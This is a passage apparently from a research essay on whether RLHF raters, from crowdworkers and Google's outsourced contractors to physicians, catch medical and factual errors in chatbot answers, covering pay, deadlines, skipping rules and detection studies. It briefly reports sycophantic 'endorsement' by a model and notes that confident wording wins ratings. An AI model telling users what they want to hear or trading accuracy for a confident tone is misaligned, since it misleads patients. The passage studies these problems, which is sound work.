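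OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent.

Anthropic selected its raters differently, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations with the model and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because they conjectured that good writers would also be good judges of answers. They did not select anyone for accuracy or for agreement with others. They later found that raters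 and researchers had agreed on about 63% of comparisons, which they call poor. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26.

Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. But they did not expect the raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A rater who doesn't take a few seconds to try a link is unlikely to look up a drug interaction.

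Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so a rater who stops to check a fact earns less per hour, which may have discouraged checking. Anthropic also hired people on Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, and found it easier to encourage very high-quality work there. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, came closer to testing whether raters could do the job. Its 56 contractors, 46 of them from the data company Surge AI, usually had at least an undergraduate degree and earned an hourly wage. Each began with a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves to monitor how often the contractors agreed with them. Here too the work was concentrated, with five people supplying about half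 of the data. A gap in one person's knowledge can therefore affect thousands of comparisons, with no colleague's vote on the same pair to reveal it.

### Users as raters

Ordinary users supply judgements without pay. ChatGPT and similar products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to an answer. On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. These users are self-selected, and the sites do not test what they know.

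Users have one advantage over hired raters: they know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to infer this from the prompt and may have got it wrong. The advantage is small for expert-level errors. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an operation will help with air under the skin probably doesn't know the answer, and will rate the response long before a surgeon tells them. Developers can nevertheless turn such ratings into a reward, as OpenAI did for an update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew in April 2025.

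### Google's outsourced raters

The best-documented case of lay raters judging medical and legal answers is Google's. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg on the people who reviewed answers from Bard, later renamed Gemini. Thousands of them worked for outside firms, including Appen and Accenture, for as little as $14 an hour. Six current contractors said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google competed with OpenAI. They had no specific expertise, yet they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes, while the raters in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers.

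Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" gave the release year of his film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988, which counted as a minor fault. That is reasonable for a singer's biography, but a single wrong number in an answer about medication may be a serious one.

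Another example in the instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A lay rater could probably find the usual dose in three minutes, but might not know that patients with poor kidney function need a lower one, and so would have no reason to search for it.

Alba's sources did not know which system had written the answers or what happened to their ratings, and they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, warned Congress in a letter that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Six Appen raters lost their jobs in June 2023 and filed a complaint alleging that the reason was their organising and Stackhouse's letter. They got their jobs back before the end of the month. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023), Appen staff who rated Google's search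 results and advertisements earned $14 to $14.50 an hour and were limited to 29 hours a week, so they could earn at most about $420 a week.

#### The rule on skipping

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on new instructions for the Gemini raters at GlobalLogic. Under the old guideline, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new one, according to Engadget, required them to rate the parts of the prompt they understood and note that they did not know the field. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, they could now skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. A rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped a niche question about cardiology, but now had to rate the answer. One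 contractor objected that skipping had been meant to improve accuracy by giving the task to someone better qualified.

It is unclear whether skipped tasks reached better-qualified people. If they dropped out of the data, the old rule would have left the model with less feedback on cardiology, while the new rule adds feedback from people who can judge the layout and tone of an answer but not its medical content.

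In September 2025 the Guardian published further testimony from GlobalLogic raters. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises it and puts their pay at $16 to $21 an hour. One rater described pressure to work faster while she handled material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for the text she was editing. GlobalLogic had thousands of such raters in the United States. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate by someone who works with the raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, though there is no public count.

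#### Google's reply

Google disputes that raters are the people who make its AI accurate. It told Bloomberg that it had other methods for improving accuracy, and that some of the worried contractors may have been scoring tone or presentation while others judged accuracy. It told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new rule on skipping would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood, and someone who doesn't know the subject can still comment on formatting. The Guardian received a similar statement.

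If these ratings are used only as measurements, the reports describe how a model is evaluated, and a mistake that a rater misses does not become part of a reward. A missed mistake could still do harm, because a company that compares two versions of a model by their ratings may release the one whose mistakes are harder to see. But the statements don't make clear how the ratings are used. Ratings collected for RLHF reach the language model only through a reward model, so "do not directly impact" would be true of them too. Google also told Bloomberg that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models".

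Whether the skipping rule is defensible depends on how Google uses the scores. If it keeps formatting scores separate from accuracy scores and records which raters said they lacked expertise, those raters' opinions on layout do no harm. If it merges the scores into one overall rating, an answer with a wrong dose gets a higher rating for being tidy. The reports are good evidence about pay, deadlines and instructions, but none of them measured how many mistakes the raters missed.

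### The market for professionals

Developers have also begun to buy professional judgement on a large scale. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) is a Chinese version of an investigation of this market by The Verge and New York Magazine. According to the article, people in the industry had come to worry that chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was the exception because its results can be checked. AI companies responded by paying professionals in other fields a total of billions of dollars to write down in detail what counts as good work.

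Scale AI and Surge AI had already hired thousands of people to write and score chatbot answers. Mercor, a newer rival, started in 2023 as an engineer-recruitment platform run by three 19-year-olds. It changed its business when AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

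#### How the firms choose people

Applicants to Mercor take a 20-minute video interview with an AI system, according to Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm. The system asks about their CVs and assesses their expertise, reasoning and communication. Applicants may retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, they first complete a written exercise in which they analyse a model's answer against a set of criteria.

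The written exercise resembles the work. An interview can show that a candidate knows cardiology, but spotting one wrong statement in a page of fluent, mostly correct text is a different skill, which the candidate may never have practised.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid part of this workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and people with recent advanced degrees who cannot find jobs. Their professional experience therefore varies widely. A recent law graduate and a lawyer with 20 years in court would both count as domain experts, but they may not catch the same mistakes.

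#### What they do

The investigation follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took a job with Mercor. She joined several hundred people inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the company buying the data only "the client".

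Mercor cancelled the project within days. Katya's next assignment was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia or Vietnam. She judged, among other things, whether the chatbot followed instructions and had a suitable tone. Generalists at GlobalLogic do similar work, so counting the people who work for a firm that recruits professionals doesn't show how many use their professional knowledge. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a similar range of work, from transcribing recordings and labelling objects in photographs to assessing AI answers in law and medicine and writing criteria for grading them.

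If a lawyer writes down the criterion that a contract must name the governing law, other people or an AI judge can apply it to new answers, which they can't do with a vote between two contracts.

#### Advertised rates and actual earnings

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. At that rate, one hour's pay would nearly match the most an Appen rater could earn in a week in 2023. But an advertised rate applies to a particular opening and does not show how many hours of work the person hired will get.

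| Work | US dollars per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Google search results and advertisements for Appen, 2023 | 14 to 14.50 | Pay reported by NPR |
| Rating Google's AI for GlobalLogic, 2025 | 16 to 21 | Pay reported by Futurism |
| Copywriting job that led Katya to Mercor | from 45 | Advertised |
| Software engineers, October 2026 | up to 120 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists, October 2026 | up to 170 | Advertised |
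| Civil rights attorneys, October 2026 | up to 400 | Advertised |
| All Mercor contractors, October 2026 | 110 | Reported average |

*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, or about $133 per person. At the reported average of $110 an hour, that is little more than an hour of paid work a day, or eight and a half hours a week. This estimate is rough because the two pay figures are rounded and come from different months, but it suggests that for most contractors the work is a sideline or an irregular source of income. Pay also varies widely. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another data worker earned in a week.

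The work can stop without warning. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* summarises a Business Insider report that Mercor ended a project for Meta on which more than 5,000 people had worked at its peak, although contractors had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a similar project for less money. A spokesperson called the information inaccurate but declined to identify the errors. If the report is right, such breaks could reduce the quality of ratings as well as raters' income, because raters who leave after a few weeks take with them what they have learned about a model's typical mistakes.

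#### Would experts cost too much?

The gap between $16 and $110 an hour may not explain why lay raters ever see medical questions. By a rough estimate, hiring professionals to rank the answers to every request for advice in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model would have cost about $71,000. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and 3.9% of their test prompts asked for advice of any kind. If the training prompts were similar, about 1,300 of them asked for advice. The estimate assumes that professionals charged $110 an hour and spent half an hour on each prompt.

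The estimate leaves out factual questions that also need an expert, the platform's fee, and the higher rates that many doctors and lawyers charge. Even ten times the estimate would be less than a fifth of what Mercor pays out in a day, so for a project of InstructGPT's size, cost alone is a weak reason to leave medical and legal answers to lay raters. Sorting the prompts and finding the right specialist may be harder than paying for the ratings. Most physicians could handle a question about lisinopril, but one about a rare disease might need one of a few hundred people, and a question about tenancy law needs a lawyer from the right jurisdiction.

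Professionals seem to be a growing part of the workforce. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. This figure covers all fields and kinds of task, so it doesn't show how often a physician judges a medical answer.

### What developers disclose about raters

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveys what developers have published about their training data and methods. It describes what OpenAI disclosed in 2022 about how it hired, screened and instructed the 40 contractors who served as raters for InstructGPT. The survey found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later work, including models that hundreds of millions of people went on to use.

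Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, add little information about who the raters are. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "crowdworkers" but doesn't specify their expertise, so they could be students on Mechanical Turk or cardiologists on a specialist platform. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't even specify how much human raters were involved.

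To judge how likely a model's raters were to notice expert-level errors, an outsider would need to know what share of its medical and legal comparisons came from people trained in those fields. It would also help to know whether raters could skip a question, how long they had, and what the developer did when a specialist disagreed with the majority. Contractors can't supply this information, since many of them, like Katya, never learn whose model they are training.

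## Can raters without medical training detect clinical mistakes?

Lay raters catch some clinical mistakes and miss many others, depending on the kind of mistake and whether anyone has asked them to look for it. Most of the evidence comes from people who read medical answers in surveys, not from raters whose judgements were used to train a model.

### Mistakes that look like good advice

Some clinical mistakes are false statements about treatment. People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. An answer recommending a daily dose reads as smoothly as one recommending a weekly dose. In *Using artificial intelligence to generate medical literature for urology patients*, a comparison of AI-written leaflets, one from Meta's older Llama 2 model gave an enlarged prostate as a reason for removing a kidney. A reader who knows only that both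 organs have something to do with urine could easily accept this.

Other advice is wrong only for a particular patient. A contraindication is a reason why someone should not have a treatment that is safe for most people. One question in the study by Shekar and colleagues concerned an elderly person who took two blood-pressure drugs, lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. Ibuprofen is commonly recommended for a sore knee, but taken with these two drugs it can injure the kidneys. To notice the danger, a rater has to connect the advice with the drugs listed in the question and know that ibuprofen interacts with them.

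An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Another parent in the same study asked when to worry about a three-month-old's cough. The physician replied that a baby who feeds vigorously is probably fine, but one who feeds less, or struggles to breathe after the parents have cleared its nose, may soon need an examination. An answer that mentioned only fever would look complete to most readers. False reassurance about urgency is just as hard to detect. A headache with disturbed vision is often a migraine and occasionally a stroke, so advice to rest in a dark room suits most people but could be disastrous for the few having a stroke.

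Omissions can be more common than false statements. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), clinicians judged that 48% of the answers from Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model, left out important information, while 16% contained wrong or inappropriate content. For this reason, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists missing warnings and poor fit with the patient's group separately from factual errors.

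A search engine is more useful for catching a wrong dose than an omission, because an omission gives the rater nothing to look up. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, argues that lay users have little independent basis for checking a recommendation and so come to depend on the system's suggestions.

### Lay impressions of accurate and inaccurate answers

Shekar and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, spread evenly over six areas of medicine, and generated an answer to each with GPT-3. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, marking "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these judgments to classify 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then picked 30 answers from each group, along with 30 written by HealthTap doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every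 participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were correct about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were correct or not.

Participants in the second experiment were not told the source of the answers. They imagined that they were the patient and rated the answers from 1 to 5, except for validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

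| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on each of these measures, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants also found them clearly easier to understand (4.48 against 3.97). Participants rated 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers "not valid", compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so they had some sense of which AI answers were worse, but it was weak. They rejected the doctors' answers more often than either, at 19%.

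In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but had no clear effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. The researchers interpreted this as a combined effect of a respected source and a good answer.

These results do not give a reliable detection rate, because the "low-accuracy" category included answers that no physician had called wrong, such as those with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes". The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In an additional test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six others who did not know it found no significant difference. Some of the answers that lay people "wrongly" accepted may therefore have been acceptable.

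The model is also obsolete, so the 44% figure can't be used to judge current chatbots, and the answers averaged only 40 to 47 words. Participants gave their impressions and were not told to look for errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) later published the work in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The title fairly describes how participants felt about the answers, but the study is weaker evidence of what raters would miss if they were paid to look for errors.

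### Asking directly about errors

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 lay people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to read 15 chatbot replies about five health problems. Five of the replies were inaccurate. The participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I think the advice is accurate".

| Inaccurate reply about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed that it was accurate |
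|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| A child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| A rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| All five combined | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Overall, participants detected 58% of the inaccurate replies, wrongly approved 23%, and were undecided about the rest. They also disagreed with 14% of the accurate replies. They did much better than the ratings of GPT-3's answers would suggest. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less than others.

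However, the test was probably easier than a rater's job. An AI wrote the inaccurate replies on request, and Denecke and Gabarron, rather than clinicians, decided which replies were inaccurate. Participants saw three replies on each problem, always with the inaccurate one second, and could go back and change their answers. Someone who reads that chest pain needs urgent care, then that it doesn't, then that it does, can notice the contradiction without knowing any medicine.

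Lay raters can miss a fault even when it has been precisely described to them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. It looked for "endorsement", where a reply agrees with the writer's account of events or judgement of other people rather than only offering comfort. Endorsement is related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 94 lay raters marked which of nine listed behaviours were present in the replies, with about three raters per reply. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. They left endorsement unmarked in 86% of the cases where both annotators considered it absent.

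With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement is also more a matter of judgement than fact, and can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. Even the two trained annotators agreed only moderately about it, with a kappa of 0.40. But the lay raters' overall verdicts were even less informative than their marks. The model endorsed the writer's view more often when told to reply as a friend than when told to reply as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who collected only helpfulness scores would have missed this difference.

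#### Does it help to ask more lay raters?

Taking a majority vote is a common remedy for unreliable raters, but it improves detection only if each rater is more likely than not to notice the mistake. If five raters judge independently and each has a 58% chance of rejecting a wrong answer, as in the chatbot survey, a majority rejects it 65% of the time. If each has only a 13% chance, the share of low-accuracy answers that participants called invalid in the GPT-3 study, a majority rejects it about 2% of the time.

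In that second situation, a single objection is more useful than the majority's judgment. If a project sent an answer to a physician whenever any of five raters objected, the physician would see half of the low-accuracy answers and 23% of the high-accuracy ones. Real raters would do worse than this calculation, because people with the same gap in their knowledge tend to miss the same mistakes. The result is still a reason to be careful with procedures that discard the rating furthest from the others.

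### What raters go by when they cannot check

A rater who can't tell whether a statement is true still has to enter a score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer influences that score. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to vary the style, such as by making the answer authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for several types of error, and were told to use Wikipedia or Google for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

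| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most factual errors of the three levels of confidence, yet crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. Even if every mark had been correct, crowdworkers would have found at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, 21% in answers with no instruction about style, and 57% in cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the sample works out to about 60 answers per style, and the figure for cautious answers is based on fewer than ten errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to check. The researchers knew what they were testing and may have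 looked harder for errors than a neutral expert would.

Letting crowdworkers search did not close the gap, and lack of time is a likely reason. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven types of error.

First impressions also seem to matter. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts had not changed. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then marked it down for accuracy too. For the same reason, raters could miss a wrong dose in an answer that makes a good first impression.

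Overall scores reflect factual errors even less directly. When a separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important, refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a confident tone is often warranted in a good answer.

Denecke and Gabarron found little effect of tone in their medical survey. But their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice, so the tentative replies may not have been tentative enough to test whether tone matters. Hosking and colleagues had a third group rate how assertive the answers were, which confirmed that their instructions had changed the tone. Their result is therefore better evidence about tone, although it comes from shopping and household topics rather than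 medicine.

#### Length and presentation

Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers and that patients often appreciate the extra detail. This preference makes sense because a longer answer has more room for warnings that a short one omits, but it also has more room for mistakes. A lay reader can see the extra detail but can't tell whether it is right.

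Length cannot explain every preference for AI answers. In the GPT-3 study, participants liked the AI answers more even though the doctors' answers were, if anything, slightly longer. Ease of reading is a more likely explanation there, since participants reported understanding the AI answers much better.

There is less evidence on layout and formatting. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), 142 people explained in their own words what affected their trust. Some named the way AI presents information as an advantage, and some said that its objective tone made them trust it more. These comments reflect what people notice and are willing to admit, not how many errors they overlook because of presentation. Anthropic's early raters are a more direct example of people mistaking presentation for substance, since they often preferred answers with web links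 that did not work.

### Different questions for patients and physicians

Medical researchers have often avoided the problem by not asking lay people to judge accuracy. The 2023 Google study compared how Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM (a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine) and clinicians answered 140 consumer health questions. A panel of nine clinicians judged whether the answers were correct, complete and safe. A panel of five lay people in India judged only whether an answer addressed what the user wanted to know and how helpful it was. One member of each panel rated each answer.

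| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (lay panel) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content (clinician panel) | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Important omissions (clinician panel) | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Potentially harmful (clinician panel) | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

The lay panel's helpfulness ratings rose by about 20 points from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM, while the share of answers with incorrect content did not fall. But Med-PaLM's answers were better overall, because omissions and potential harm fell steeply and only three or four more answers contained incorrect content, so the higher ratings do not show that the panel was fooled. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* suggests that Med-PaLM's longer answers reduced omissions but gave it more opportunities to make mistakes. The lay ratings could not show how far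 Med-PaLM still was from the clinicians, whose answers were rated only somewhat more helpful but contained incorrect content about a thirteenth as often.

*Between Knowledge and Care* (2025), a more recent study of AI advice for type 2 diabetes, made a similar division. It examined patients' experiences in one phase and had seven physicians judge accuracy, safety and other qualities in another.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because physicians and lay people rated the same answers. Five physicians and ten lay people read replies from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians' ratings of medical accuracy differed between the models, averaging 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49 out of 5. Lay ratings of trustworthiness barely differed, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. The lay instructions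 defined trustworthiness as whether an answer "sounds" reliable and believable, so the lay participants were rating their impressions.

Lay people rated the models differently on actionability, meaning whether an answer gave clear steps to take. Their average ratings were 4.36, 3.87 and 3.65, which put the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings. But within each model's 30 answers, the correlation between actionability and physician-rated accuracy ranged from −0.19 to 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lay panel might therefore pick the better model for reasons that happen to correlate with accuracy, and still be unable to identify the inaccurate answers.

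Lay trust followed the physicians' ratings of logical consistency more closely, with correlations of 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude. Readers can often judge from the text alone whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations between trust and medical accuracy were 0.03 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. The study had few questions and dozens of correlations, so any single figure could be due to chance, and the exception for Gemini needs to be tested in a larger study. The physicians also agreed only moderately with one another.

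### What lay ratings can measure

Lay people are the right judges of whether an explanation is clear, whether its tone is bearable for a frightened person, and whether they would know what to do next. Physicians cannot reliably make these judgements for them. In the comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, the GPT-5 answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, with correlations of about −0.37. A physician might approve such an answer without noticing that the patient could not follow it.

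However, whether advice is useful depends partly on whether it is medically correct. Clear instructions to take the wrong dose are worse than vague ones, so a high score for clarity or actionability is a good sign only after a qualified person has checked the advice. Trust ratings are the least suitable substitute for that check, because they rise with the same confident wording that made crowdworkers overlook factual errors. Preference comparisons have the same weakness because they mix impressions of trustworthiness with sound judgements of clarity.

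None of these studies compared lay raters with and without a search engine, or gave them an hour instead of a few minutes. More time would probably help with errors that a reader can look up, such as a weekly drug described as daily. To find omissions, it may be better to ask lay readers what they would do after reading the answer. If a parent replies that they would wait until the baby had a fever, a physician can see at once that the answer left something out.

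## Do doctors catch clinical mistakes more reliably?

Doctors know things that lay raters don't, but they still miss many clinical mistakes, and in some studies they missed most of them. Whether they catch a mistake depends largely on whether they were asked to look for mistakes, whether they check a source, and whether they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. The doctors in these studies were building or checking test sets, editing messages to patients, or solving written cases, and none were rating answers for training.

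Doctors catch mistakes fairly well when the search is narrow. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one deliberate mistake. In one text, a newborn has a broken collarbone after a long labour. The right treatment is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt to keep the arm still. The text was based on an exam question whose wrong options included surgery, which a lay reader could easily accept.

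Two doctors checked 569 of the texts for mistakes and marked the sentence containing any mistake they found. They correctly judged whether there was a mistake in 80% and 72% of the texts, compared with about 50% for giving the same verdict every time. When scoring also required marking the right sentence, their scores fell to 66% and 67%. The task was easier than rating a chatbot's answer because mistakes were common, no text had more than one, and in the texts based on real hospital notes the mistake had to contradict at least two other passages.

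### Mistakes in long chatbot answers

A chatbot may write a page of mostly correct advice with a mistake in one phrase. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how often people find such mistakes. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about children's infections and cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. A language model proposed the questions, and a researcher picked the realistic ones. Three other models wrote the answers and were instructed to include a factual error in 140 of them.

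The checking had three steps:

1. Twenty first-pass annotators (AI researchers, students training for medical professions, and medical professionals) rated the accuracy of whole answers from 1 to 3. They then went through each answer section by section, a section being a paragraph or list item, and marked false statements and misjudged certainty, risk or urgency. Most answers had at least two annotators.
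2. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, acted as an AI judge and looked for mistakes in the same sections.
3. Adjudicators ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of them sections where annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman hired 21 general practitioners at $130 an hour and 156 fact-checkers at $30 an hour. Both groups read the comments of whoever had reported a mistake, and the fact-checkers also had to look for a source.

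Individual annotators found 21% of the errors that the medical adjudicators upheld and 20% of those that the fact-checkers upheld. There were only six sections in which every annotator marked an error. The missed errors were not all trivial. In 35% of their initial verdicts, the medical adjudicators found incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

One question came from the parent of a teenager who had cramps and greasy stools after fatty meals. The chatbot's answer included Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. Crohn's disease can affect the small intestine, where the body absorbs fat, but ulcerative colitis affects the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The medical adjudicator found nothing wrong with this at first. After reading GPT-5's objection, the adjudicator wrote "I was initially wrong" and called the error major.

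#### Why the medical professionals found the fewest

| | AI researchers | Students | Medical professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Had to consult a source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection rate, by medical adjudication | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Detection rate, by fact-checkers' adjudication | 35% | 23% | 11% |
| Precision, by medical adjudication | 90% | 89% | 80% |

The AI researchers and students in this table had to find at least one trustworthy web page for every answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. An AI researcher without medical training is a lay rater in medicine, so the table may partly compare lay raters who looked things up with professionals who did not. It therefore does not show that medical training makes people worse at finding errors.

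The groups were also very small, and they read different, non-random selections of sections. One hurried doctor could have lowered the figure for all eight. The published margins of error (9% to 14% for the professionals) don't account for this, because Cecil and Freedman calculated them by resampling answers rather than people.

The list of errors to be found also has problems. GPT-5 alone proposed 389 of the 834 sections. If GPT-5 tends to flag answers that depart from published advice, people who work from published advice will match it more often than doctors who judge from experience. One answer put the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis at 200% to 300% of the standard amount, and GPT-5 flagged it. A fact-checker found hospital guidance that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than others. The medical adjudicator agreed that the section contained errors, but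 wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

Cecil and Freedman also told the annotators that they didn't have to check references, but the adjudicators could count a false reference as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections in which medical adjudicators upheld an error had received a comment about citations.

The adjudicators' second look may have inflated the count further. Medical adjudicators who had found no error, or who felt unable to judge without research, read the comments and then answered again, "assuming the comments are correct". This raised the share of verdicts that found an error from 65% to 85%, so almost a quarter of the verdicts that found an error depended on comments the doctors had been told to accept. When two medical adjudicators judged the same section, they agreed barely more often than by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05).

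For these reasons, we can conclude little from how the three groups ranked. The low overall detection rate is better supported because it held in every group and with both kinds of adjudicator. Even the AI researchers missed almost two thirds of the upheld errors.

A check on a second dataset supports the same conclusion. Domain experts had marked errors in MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 reported errors in 65 sections that the experts had left unmarked, and medical adjudicators upheld 51 of them. One was about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that draws fluid from around the fetus. Others were about details such as whether the test involves stirrups, which the experts may have thought too unimportant to mark.

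#### The AI judge's results

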